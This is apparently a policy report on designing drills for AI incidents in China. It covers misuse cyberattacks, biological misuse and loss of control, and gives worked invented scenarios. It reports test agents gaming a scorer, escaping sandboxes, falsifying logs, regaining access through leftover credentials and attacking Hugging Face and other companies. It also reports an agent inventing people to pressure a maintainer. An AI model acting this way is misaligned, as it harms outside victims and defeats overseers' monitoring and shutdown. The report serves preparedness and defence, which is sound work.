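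Tracing the activity to an account may not identify the attacker. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack others. China's real-name rules for online services should make it easier to link an account to a person, but they help less when the key is stolen, because the account belongs to a victim.

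Other clues can mislead too. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that the Korean attacker entered a birth date that would make a person 19, then asked an AI tool to draft a CV describing that person as a 26-year-old researcher. Nobody has verified any of it. A drill could include a similar document and see whether police announce a suspect based on it.

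The drill would also have to test the incident-reporting deadline. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. An operator that notices an intruder after 67 hours and reports it 50 minutes later may meet the deadline, but too late for the report to help. The rules appear to concern incidents on an operator's own network. If someone uses a model to attack a bank, the model's provider may have had no incident of its own, and a drill could establish whether it must report, and to whom.

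Someone must then decide whether to suspend the attacker's access. Suspending it at once may stop a theft, but waiting may reveal other victims. If the provider hesitates, it is unclear who can order it to act. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council needs explicit legal authority to suspend high-risk AI systems. Zhou had extreme risks in mind, but a drill might show that officials also lack clear authority in smaller cases.

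Suspending an attacker's account at one company may achieve little if the attacker also uses other companies' models. CrowdStrike concluded that the Korean attacker had connected an automated security-testing tool mainly to a model from DeepSeek, and had also used models from Zhipu AI (Z.AI) and xAI through Anthropic's coding tool. A provider that closes an account therefore needs to give its competitors, who may be in another country, enough information to recognise the attacker without sharing customers' private data.

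The hardest case is an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines, because no company can suspend or recall it. Chinese organisers have particular reason to practise this. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, published safety tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. According to AI Safety in China, it rated two high risk and nine medium risk. In one type of test, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Those models are now old, but anyone who kept copies can still run them.

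In the drill, the referee could announce that the attackers have switched to such a model. The players would then need other measures, such as asking a hosting company to cut off rented machines or getting every exposed organisation to repair the flaw. The model's developer would still be useful, since its engineers know what the model does well. Banning the model would be a poor response, because copies would remain and defenders use the same models. Hugging Face, for example, used a model from Z.AI to analyse a break-in at the company.

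### A worked example

In this invented example, a four-day drill in a fictional coastal province involves 30 organisations that use the same customer-booking software. One team uses AI agents to attack six of them (two banks, two hospitals, a water company and a port) on designated systems or replicas. The other 24 are not attacked but must react to warnings.

The remaining players are two rival companies that sell access to AI models, the developer of an open-weight model, the provincial police, the provincial internet regulator, the health and finance regulators, CNCERT and the government's press office. A referee logs everything the attackers do.

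| Hour | Inject | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Provider A's monitoring flags a business account that is working faster than any person could. The user claims to be running an authorised security test. | Provider A: suspend the account now, or watch it while checking the claim? |
| 8 | Police trace the account to a logistics company. Somebody stole its API key, and its deliveries depend on the same key. | Police and Provider A: cancel the key and stop the deliveries, or give the company time to replace it? |
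| 14 | A bank learns that an intruder copied the records of at least 100 customers. Staff have checked only a small part of the logs. | Bank: report now with an uncertain number, or finish counting? |
| 20 | After Provider A cancels the key, the same activity resumes through Provider B. | Provider A and the internet regulator: what may A tell a competitor, and who asks B to act? |
| 30 | The attackers switch to an open-weight model on rented machines abroad. | Police and the internet regulator: whom can they ask for help now? |
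| 44 | CNCERT finds that the attackers are entering through the booking software. Its maker needs five days to write a repair. | Health and finance regulators: disconnect the software everywhere, or keep it running under closer watch? |
| 60 | The bank's count rises from 100 customers to 2,400. A journalist already has the lower figure. | Provincial government: what should it publish, and does the incident now deserve a higher grade? |

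The organisers have to adjust the injects to what players do. If Provider A suspends the account at hour 3, the organisers can bring forward the attackers' move to Provider B. If nobody cancels the key, the attackers keep using it and the inject at hour 20 has to wait. A team that acts well should see some benefit, or players will conclude that their choices don't matter.

The rising count comes from a real case. KB Kookmin first reported 119 affected people, then raised the figure to 2,210 after a detailed review with its regulator, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). Daishin Securities took ten days to review more than 60,000 suspicious signals and confirm a leak. The players should therefore meet again about two weeks after the drill to compare their early reports with what they eventually found.

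### Measuring the response

Four measures would show most of what the organisers need to know. The results below are also invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from first entry to detection, for the six attacked organisations | 23 hours; one organisation never noticed |
| Time from Provider A's first alert to its warning to Provider B | 26 hours |
| Share of the 30 affected operators warned within 24 hours of the discovery about the booking software | 70% (21 operators) |
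| Share of the bank's affected customers included in its first report | 4% (100 of 2,400) |

The referee can calculate all four from the attackers' log and the players' messages. The fourth can be calculated only because the organisers planted the customer records and know how many the attackers copied. Investigators of a real breach don't have that number to check against.

The 26-hour delay would be worth investigating first. Provider A's alert came at hour 3, so its warning reached Provider B at hour 29, nine hours after the attackers had moved there. Perhaps the staff who noticed the attack had no contact at the other company, or lawyers spent a day deciding what they could share. Organisers could use note-takers with a standard template, as RAND did in its games, to find out which it was, since a missing contact needs a telephone list and a legal delay may need a new rule.

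Sending a warning is also easier than getting people to act on it. South Korea's financial supervisor sent malicious addresses to about 500 firms within days of the first breaches, but more firms reported attacks later in the month. If only 12 of the 21 warned operators in the invented drill checked their software, 40% of all affected operators would have acted. That figure is more useful than the 70% that were warned.

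Turning these measures into points would be risky. In the annual cyber exercise, defenders have harmed their own services to protect their scores, and providers could do the same. Suppose attackers have four accounts, and a provider earns 100 points for each one it closes and loses 10 points for each hour it takes to close them all. A careful provider finds and closes the four accounts in six hours and gets 340 points. A hasty one closes 2,000 suspicious accounts in the first hour, including all four, and gets 390 points, even though 1,996 of those accounts didn't belong to the attackers.

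The hasty provider wins after cutting off 1,996 legitimate customers, perhaps including a hospital that uses the model to sort messages from patients. Deducting one point for every ten customers wrongly cut off would reduce that provider's score to about 190. But the formula would still reward a provider that closed the accounts quickly and told nobody, leaving the attackers free to continue elsewhere. Awarding points for each warning sent would solve that, but providers could then flood hospitals with vague alerts.

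A scoring rule could also reward banks for checking less of their logs. If a bank lost a point for each affected customer in its first report, it might lose 100 points after checking a little of its log and 2,400 after checking all of it. Nothing suggests that KB Kookmin undercounted on purpose, but this rule would give other banks a reason to do so. It would be better to let banks report a range, with a penalty if the true number falls outside it and a smaller one if the range is too wide to be useful.

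The referee should also check defenses directly. In late October, three more Korean firms reported breaches, two weeks after most financial firms had rated their own defenses adequate in an emergency check, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*. For the first few drills, organisers could publish the times and shares without ranking anyone. Providers and agencies that have never practised together will make mistakes, and they are more likely to admit them if there is no prize to lose.

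### Biological and chemical misuse

Biological misuse is unsuitable for a live-fire exercise. A hacker can prove a break-in by leaving a harmless marker, but making a dangerous virus would create the hazard the drill is meant to prepare for. Biological misuse still deserves a drill. AISI found that AI models make non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus as they would be with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. They would still have to carry out the plan. Anthropic's September 2026 report also has a category for biological misuse.

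Chinese officials and scholars have noticed these dangers. The government's November 2025 arms control white paper called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both peaceful and military uses) "increasingly prominent", AI Safety in China reports. The paper's section on biological weapons did not mention AI. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has warned that models modified to remove their safeguards make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials.

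A practical drill would combine a tabletop exercise with a public-health drill. AI companies, police and regulators would talk through their decisions while health workers carried out real tasks, such as sending dummy samples from hospitals to a laboratory and tracing the contacts of invented patients. The drill should above all test whether anyone connects information from the two sides. Suppose an AI company closes the account of a user who has been asking worrying questions about viruses, and ten days later two hospitals in the user's city report an unusual pneumonia. Neither event is alarming by itself, and reports of them would normally go to different agencies.

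*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) offers a simple method for writing such scenarios, which is to name a threat, describe a plausible course of events, list the ways a government could detect it and respond, and then look for gaps. One of the paper's three scenarios concerns users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The paper also recommends regular drills and a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies. In the example above, the AI company could call that hotline on the day it closed the account.

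A drill for a biological attack should begin before the first patient falls ill. Britain's Exercise Cygnus started several weeks into its simulated outbreak, and starting that late would leave the AI company with almost nothing to do. A chemical attack needs a different timetable because victims may fall ill within minutes. Firefighters and hospitals would act first, and the AI company would then trace the user and check whether anyone else had asked for the same help.

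The scenario must not contain usable technical detail. Players need to know how many people are ill, how quickly the disease spreads, how long symptoms take to appear and which laboratories can identify it, but not how anyone made it. The scripted message from the AI company can include specialists' judgment that the model's answers were dangerous, without reproducing the questions or the answers. Many people handle scenario papers, and slides about China's cyber exercises have already turned up on a hacker forum. A detailed plot written by experts would also reveal which methods they thought would work.

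An invented disease makes the drill less useful for doctors because they can't practise a specific treatment, but they can do that in ordinary outbreak drills with known diseases. If the players propose something that depends on technical details, such as a particular way of cleaning a building, a few specialists with security clearance could tell the referee whether it would work without explaining why.

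## What would a drill for loss of control have to simulate?

Players in a drill for loss of control should start without knowing whether anything is wrong. Defenders against AI misuse know they are under attack, even if they struggle to identify the attacker. A developer whose own AI system has exceeded its limits may see only a test that is running oddly, while the damage appears at another company that can't tell where it comes from. The drill has to cover the days before anyone declares an emergency, the decision to stop a system that people depend on, and the search for anything that keeps running afterwards.

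Organisers can base the drill on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Other tests also went wrong that year, but this one has an unusually detailed public timeline.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, then used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

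About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. These agents did serious damage while pursuing a test score, so a drill scenario doesn't need an AI with hostile ambitions.

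The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including preparations from 9 July onwards, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

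Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack but that the company did not know which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about its internal systems that seemed unrelated. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

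Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software service. They rebuilt it and cyber tests resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

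| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the agents' return to the internet (8 July) to the alert that led to their discovery (19 July) | 11.5 days |
| From Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) to OpenAI's finding that its agents were probably responsible (20 July) | 4 days |
| From the alert on 19 July to the first steps to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From those first steps to the shutdown of the last version of the model that OpenAI found (29 July) | 10 days |
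| From OpenAI's finding to its public notice (21 July) | 1 day |

A drill should time all five. OpenAI began stopping the test within six hours of the alert and told the public a day after its finding, but it took more than a week to notice the problem and another ten days to finish the shutdown. Hugging Face, the victim, had stopped the attack six days before OpenAI received the alert. These times come mainly from OpenAI's account, because METR's agreement with the company excluded OpenAI's response to the incident.

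A drill should also simulate a weekend emergency. All three OpenAI alerts (27 June, 5 July and 19 July) came on a Saturday or Sunday, as did most of the intrusion at Hugging Face. A drill on a Tuesday morning, with every manager at a desk, would not test how people respond when managers are away.

### How loss of control differs from an intrusion

Unexplained scanning of an internal network is normally a strong sign of an intruder. At OpenAI it had an innocent explanation, because the agents were taking a hacking test that involved some alarming activity. Drill organisers should therefore hide the real signs of loss of control among the odd activity that testing normally produces, and include some false alarms.

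In a loss of control, the trouble also comes from the developer's own system. A bank that finds an intruder wants to remove it, but a developer may have good reasons to keep its system running, such as an expensive test or a launch date. The developer also holds evidence that the victim needs. In July, Hugging Face knew that it had been robbed and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved, but for several days nobody connected the two, even though the evidence Hugging Face collected included OpenAI's name for one of its own servers.

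Switching off the original system may not be enough. The agents had left scripts on Hugging Face's machines, used a storage account at one outside company and taken over a customer's program at another. OpenAI does not report that the model itself escaped. But if a model's parameters left the developer's systems, the model could run on other people's computers, where the developer's shutdown command would not reach it. A drill should include both situations, because the developer would have to clean up what the agents left behind in the first and get help from outsiders in the second.

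Responders' own tools may also depend on the AI they are investigating. Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model because the safety filters of commercial ones could not tell a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Using that model also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, on the company's own machines. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that responders should not assume their tools will work on real attack material.

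The agents' records were too long for people to read, so METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate lies from the model but could not rule them out, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious. Halfway through a drill, the referee could plant a serious error in a summary from the players' usual AI tool or forbid them to use the tool.

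The records may be unreliable. METR found false entries in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agent records, which made an agent appear to run one command while it ran another. All were small experiments, and the entries seem to have been meant to fool the scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two organisations may be describing different records, but responders who trust a single log take a risk. Organisers can test whether players do so by giving them one false log and a network record that contradicts it.

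### When does it become an emergency?

The responders of 27 June had to judge whether strange behaviour was serious enough to stop the test. A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found that companies' safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that governments had no shared list of warning signs, and that detection relied mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking.

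Somani and colleagues recommend a common definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting an incident, mandatory reporting, protection for employees who raise the alarm, and quick, flexible containment measures. They also want developers to write escalation protocols (rules on who must be told, and when) and to hold regular exercises on them. They warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may be insufficient and that containment may fail if an AI has already gained control of significant resources. OpenAI is now adding triggers based on severity to its response plan.

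A threshold needs a scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, the report known as the Loss of Control Playbook, reviewed 130 works and found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containment is still possible.
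- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

They separate deviation from bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American assessment of national risks. The attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation, since the known losses were mostly credentials, code and data. A drill can rehearse the response to a deviation or a bounded loss of control, but not to a strict one, because no response would then be possible.

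The scale works better for classifying past disasters than for making decisions in the first hours of one. Stix and colleagues wanted to plot severity against persistence, or how hard an incident is to stop, but they had too little information on persistence and used the same estimate of economic damage for both. An agent that has hidden copies of itself on twenty machines but harmed nobody would therefore score low on both, although it might be very hard to stop. TC260's grades have the same weakness. A drill could ask players for a second grade, based on whether they can list every place where the system is running and stop it there.

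The Playbook mainly recommends preparation. Before using an AI system, an organisation should consider how critical the setting is, what the system could reach and affect there, and which actions it has permission to take, then remove any access or permissions the task does not require. Keeping the answers on file would also help responders, because an on-call engineer could immediately see, for example, that a suspect agent can send emails but cannot move money. Drill organisers should check whether that file exists and whether staff can find it at night.

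### Stopping a valuable system on weak evidence

Suppose pausing a system costs 2 million yuan, an unchecked loss of control would cause 400 million yuan of harm, and a pause would prevent all of that harm. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2/400, or 0.5%. If 2% of alarms are real, pausing for each of 100 alarms would cost 200 million yuan and prevent 800 million yuan of harm.

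But 98 of those 100 pauses would be mistakes. Staff would soon learn that alarms are usually false, and managers would ask who keeps stopping the work. The company might also bear only part of the harm. If it expected to pay for a tenth, it would save money by pausing only when the chance that an alarm was real exceeded 5%, so it would ignore alarms that the rest of society would want it to act on. The numbers are invented, but the conflict is real, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the manager whose project would stop.

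OpenAI has since changed its default so that staff no longer need to prove something is wrong before they pause an activity. Its new monitoring sends them the most severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company also plans to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

The 30-minute rule might have prevented the theft on 19 July, when agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's storage about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. But it would have been difficult to apply because responders did not know at first which test had set off the alert. They would have had to stop everything connected to the service, or first find the right test among many. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests by type. A drill should check that such tools work, and that the person on duty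 knows how to use them and can do so without a vice-president's permission.

OpenAI also claims, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An independent referee could test this by running the monitors on the recorded activity mixed with ordinary traffic and counting both correct and false alarms.

### Shutdown and proof that it worked

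*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before people relax the containment. Reconnecting everything too soon recreates the conditions in which the trouble began.

Loss of control can recur after a shutdown, as it did twice at OpenAI. Agents got out again soon after the restart of 7 July. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found tools and an encrypted key that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A drill should therefore leave something like a working password in place after the first shutdown and test whether players find it before restarting.

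Gruetzemacher recommends different measures for accidents and for an AI that deliberately resists control. Accidents call for automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. Deliberate resistance calls for increasingly severe steps, from isolating machines to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, cutting power. The agents of July 2026 do not fit neatly into either category, since they started cooperating without anyone planning it but also tried to falsify records. Responders should not have to decide which category applies before they act, and a pause is a sensible first step in both cases.

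A shutdown also depends on companies other than the developer. The developer may have to call a cloud provider at night and ask it to switch off machines that belong to a third company. The provider must be able to confirm the caller's authority, because a false shutdown order would itself be an effective attack. A false order to cancel a shutdown would be equally harmful, and Gruetzemacher expects that a capable AI might use deception to survive. Players should practise confirming orders by calling back on a number agreed in advance. Which official could compel an unwilling provider is a separate legal question.

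Proving that a shutdown is complete is the most neglected part. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the family of models was shut down, but six days later they found and stopped another, little-used version. An engineer's statement is therefore not enough proof. In a drill, the referee knows how many copies exist because the organisers made them, and can compare that number with the players' claim.

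### Essential services and public notice

A hospital or control room that uses the AI will suffer from the shutdown even if the AI never harmed it. At the highest level of Gruetzemacher's scheme, people on life support could lose power. Nobody should switch off a power grid for practice, so ministers would have to discuss that case in a tabletop exercise. But a hospital can practise on a smaller scale by triaging simulated patients for an afternoon without its AI system. Gruetzemacher points out that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know its effects will be manageable, so practising without the AI also makes it easier to decide to shut it down.

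The developer would have to notify several groups. In the July case, these included Hugging Face, the outside companies whose services the agents had used, and the maker of the faulty software. Hugging Face told the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's technical report names companies it notified but no government agency. In a Chinese drill, the developer would have to notify at least the CAC, the police and CNCERT, and organisers should record when each one heard and from whom.

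The public notice is hard to write because the developer may not know whether the system has stopped. Hugging Face handled this fairly well on 16 July, reporting what it had found, what it did not know and what users should do. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice on 21 July and added updates on 29 July and 26 August. Players should write a first notice and at least one correction. China's national plan normally allows up to 24 hours before the first press conference, and players should also decide when that period starts, since an incident like OpenAI's might be weeks old before anyone recognises it as serious.

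### A drill from Saturday to Wednesday

In this invented example, a Chinese developer runs a model that its engineers use as an agent and a city's ambulance control room uses to sort emergency calls. A simple scripted program without any AI stands in for the escaped agent and copies itself only inside a closed replica of the companies' networks. The players are the developer, a cloud company, a map company, the ambulance service, the city and provincial governments, the internet regulator and the police.

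| Time | What the players see | What only the referee knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 22:00 | An agent is copying a very large file to a second data centre. | An engineer scheduled a backup and forgot to record it. | On-call engineer: pause the agent, or find out more first? |
| Sunday 01:00 | The engineer calls back and explains the backup. | The explanation is true. | Developer: who may lift the pause, and who informs the cloud company, which has already had a warning? |
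| Sunday 15:00 | A test agent is scanning the internal network. The test involves hacking, so some scanning is normal. | The agent has left its test and is starting copies. | Shift leader: pause this test, every test or nothing? |
| Sunday 19:00 | The map company announces that AI agents have broken in. It does not know whose they are. | They are the developer's. | Both companies: does either call the other? |
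| Monday 02:00 | A message in the safety director's name tells the cloud company to cancel the shutdown. | The director did not send it. | Cloud company: whose orders count, and how can it check? |
| Monday 09:00 | Copies may be running on the machines that serve customers, including the ambulance control room. | Two are. | Developer, regulator and city: switch off the service, and how soon? |
| Monday 20:00 | Two search teams have found and stopped 11 copies. | There were 12. The last is in a backup that will restart on Wednesday. | Developer: announce that the incident is over? |
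| Wednesday 10:00 | The scanning starts again. | The backup has restarted. | Provincial government: who corrects Monday's announcement? |

The referee should skip any event that the players have prevented. If they find the twelfth copy on Monday, Wednesday is quiet.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Measure | Saturday's false alarm | Sunday's real one |
|---|---|---|
| From alert to pause | 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes |
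| From alert to first call outside the company | 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| From learning the truth to correcting what others had heard | 9 hours | 3 hours |

The developer reacted much more slowly to the real alarm and called nobody outside until an hour after the map company had gone public. The first alarm may have made the staff reluctant to stop work again. Stix and colleagues worry about a similar effect, in which "crying wolf" makes people sceptical of the danger as a whole. The hacking test may also have made the second alarm harder to interpret. Organisers could separate the two explanations by repeating the drill at several companies and giving half of them the real alarm first, although with only a few companies any difference might be due to chance.

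The referee should judge Saturday's pause by what the engineer knew at 22:00. A large, unexplained copy to another data centre is a good reason to pause, and penalising a mistaken pause would teach staff to wait next time. The nine-hour delay in telling the cloud company that the alarm was false deserves more criticism, because outsiders become less willing to respond to warnings if false ones aren't withdrawn.

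Monday's announcement was also avoidable. Suppose one search team found eight copies and the other found nine, with six in common, for a total of 11. Ecologists estimate animal populations from such overlaps by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common. Here, 8 × 9 / 6 gives 12, so the teams should have suspected that one copy was missing. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every copy is equally easy to find. If both teams forget to look in the backups, for instance, the estimate will tend to be too low. The method can therefore show that a search is unfinished, but it can't prove that one is complete.

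The ambulance control room would practise with dummy calls while real calls went through the normal system. Suppose 60 calls arrive each hour, and without the AI agent its staff can handle only 48. The queue grows by 12 calls an hour, so after five hours 60 callers are waiting and a new caller would wait 75 minutes. That is far too long for someone having a heart attack, so the city needs extra staff before the shutdown begins. It must weigh the time needed to bring them in against what the agent could do in the meantime.

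### Can people rehearse something that has never happened?

A serious loss of control has no precedent, so any scenario will probably be wrong in important ways. One participant in the Washington exercise of April 2025 doubted that any plan could cover every such crisis. A wrong scenario may do harm, because people tend to repeat what they have practised. Britain's pandemic exercise left out mass testing and lockdowns, and ministers later had to improvise both. An AI drill built around agents that chase test scores could likewise leave people unprepared for a system that is patient and hides its intentions.

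Wasil and colleagues borrow from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also have to prepare for threats without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. The details of an attack may be new, but somebody will still have to decide whether to stop a system, call another company at night and explain uncertain facts to the public. Many of the failures in July 2026 involved ordinary tasks like these. On-call staff let a suspicious test continue, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand how significant the agents' message board was, and two companies investigated the same attack separately. A drill about a completely different accident in the same test environment could have exposed the first two failures.

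Gruetzemacher treats cases where control cannot be regained as a matter for prevention, since no response plan would help. Drills cannot show how an AI more capable than any current system would react to an attempt to stop it. Varying the scenario each time and keeping the next one secret would at least discourage players from memorising a single script.

A capable agent might also read the plan. The secrets that agents took from OpenAI's storage on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so responders cannot assume that their systems are private. For part of the drill, players should assume that the agent can read their email and chat, and should respond using telephones, paper contact lists and code words that nobody has stored on a computer.

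## Can an AI drill use live systems without causing harm?

An AI drill can use some live systems, as the annual cyber exercise does. Defenders can monitor their real systems, and companies can make real phone calls to each other at night. The AI agents should not run on live systems yet. In 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into real companies several times, and the people running the tests sometimes found out months later.

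### How human exercises limit harm

Unlike the MPS, some foreign organisers have published the limits they set on attackers. *Red Cell Rules of Engagement* (2016) governed the attackers in the Cyber Defense Exercise, a contest that the US National Security Agency ran for students. The students defended networks set up for the exercise, so a mistake would not have hurt a bank's customers. The rules were still strict, and every attacker had to sign them.

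The rules barred attackers from certain addresses, including the scoring servers and the routers that connected each team, and the referee could add other addresses and user accounts to the list. Anyone who attacked the scoring service would be banned and sent home. To limit damage, attackers could never flood a network with traffic, and they could shut down a defender's machine only between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. They also had to stop at once if the referee told them to, and to record the time, method and result of every successful attack.

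Commercial testers work under similar terms. Their contracts define the targets, list excluded systems, set conditions for stopping and require testers to tell the client if they come across real customer data, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the cybersecurity news site SC Media.

One of the student rules would be dangerous on a working network. It let attackers ask the referee for permission to destroy any extra machine that lacked the organisers' scoring software. In a hospital, a machine missing from the organisers' list might control laboratory equipment. On live systems, anything not on the list has to be off limits. Attackers who find an unlisted machine could report it to the referee, who could ask its owner whether to add it.

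All of these rules depend on the attackers following them. A human tester knows what a hospital is, can call the referee when in doubt, and could lose a job or face prosecution for ignoring the list. Hong Kong's organisers can also watch their attackers because they keep them in one room. An AI agent has no job to lose, and it may take hundreds of steps before anyone reads its records.

### Replicas and live tests of banks

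Running a drill on a replica instead of live systems removes most of the danger. Locked Shields, which a NATO-accredited cyber defense centre in Estonia has organised since 2010, uses a replica. National teams defend the networks of an invented country, and the organisers' own attackers attack every team in similar ways. Nobody depends on these networks, so the attackers can black out the invented country's power grid, which no referee could allow on a real grid. The teams also answer journalists and deal with legal problems while the attack continues.

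China could hold AI drills on cyber ranges. In 2022, CSET counted 19 provinces that had built ranges or were building them. In 2021, more than 30 teams competed for 32 hours over simulated electricity, transport, water, e-government and media systems in a Chengdu contest modeled on Locked Shields. Some Chinese ranges include real industrial equipment. Policymakers also want "digital twin" ranges, which copy the structure of a particular city's network instead of a typical one.

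Few cyber ranges look much like a real network, according to CSET, and a rough likeness is good enough for most users, but it may not be for an AI drill. Organisers can copy only what they know about, so a replica will lack the weaknesses that often matter, such as a forgotten server, a supplier's old account or an employee who shares a password.

European regulators have found a cautious way to test live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, normally requires important financial firms to undergo a "threat-led" penetration test at least every three years. Specialists first study which criminals or states are likely to attack the firm and how they work. Testers then spend about three months imitating those attackers against the live systems behind the firm's critical services.

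Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, and it can stop the testers at any time. The security staff find out afterwards, when the two sides go through the attack together. This corrects two weaknesses of the Chinese exercise, because defenders cannot prepare for a known date and have no ranking to protect. The testers have no points to win either, so they can go slowly near a payment system. However, the method is expensive, and because it covers one firm at a time, it would reveal little about what happens when 30 organisations call the same regulator on the same night.

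European testers can test a bank's live systems because a few accountable people decide on each risky step, whereas an AI agent makes many of those decisions itself.

### Tests that reached real companies

Several of the known accidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a company that examines new models for the leading AI developers. In these tests, Irregular tells a model to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden information. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during such tests. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

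The models should not have had internet access, but Irregular's setup allowed it by mistake. In one scenario, the invented target had the same name as a real company, and some models attacked the real one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check that a name is not already in use, but they missed this company because its web address was not widely known.

Anthropic's experience shows how long such a breach can go unnoticed. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations across six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. Software that one model published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.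 Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic's rate, six runs in 141,006, is about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, although The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not specify the total number of incidents. These rates are low, but AI tests involve many runs. At Anthropic's rate, a drill with 10,000 runs would have roughly a one in three chance of at least one break-in. This estimate assumes the runs are independent, which is not quite right, since four of the six hit the same victim.

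The rate can also be far higher. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge from July 2026, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full ability, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused.

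Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). At that rate, ten runs would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one such incident. AISI's conditions were unusually permissive, but organisers who gave agents as much freedom as real criminals have would create similar conditions.

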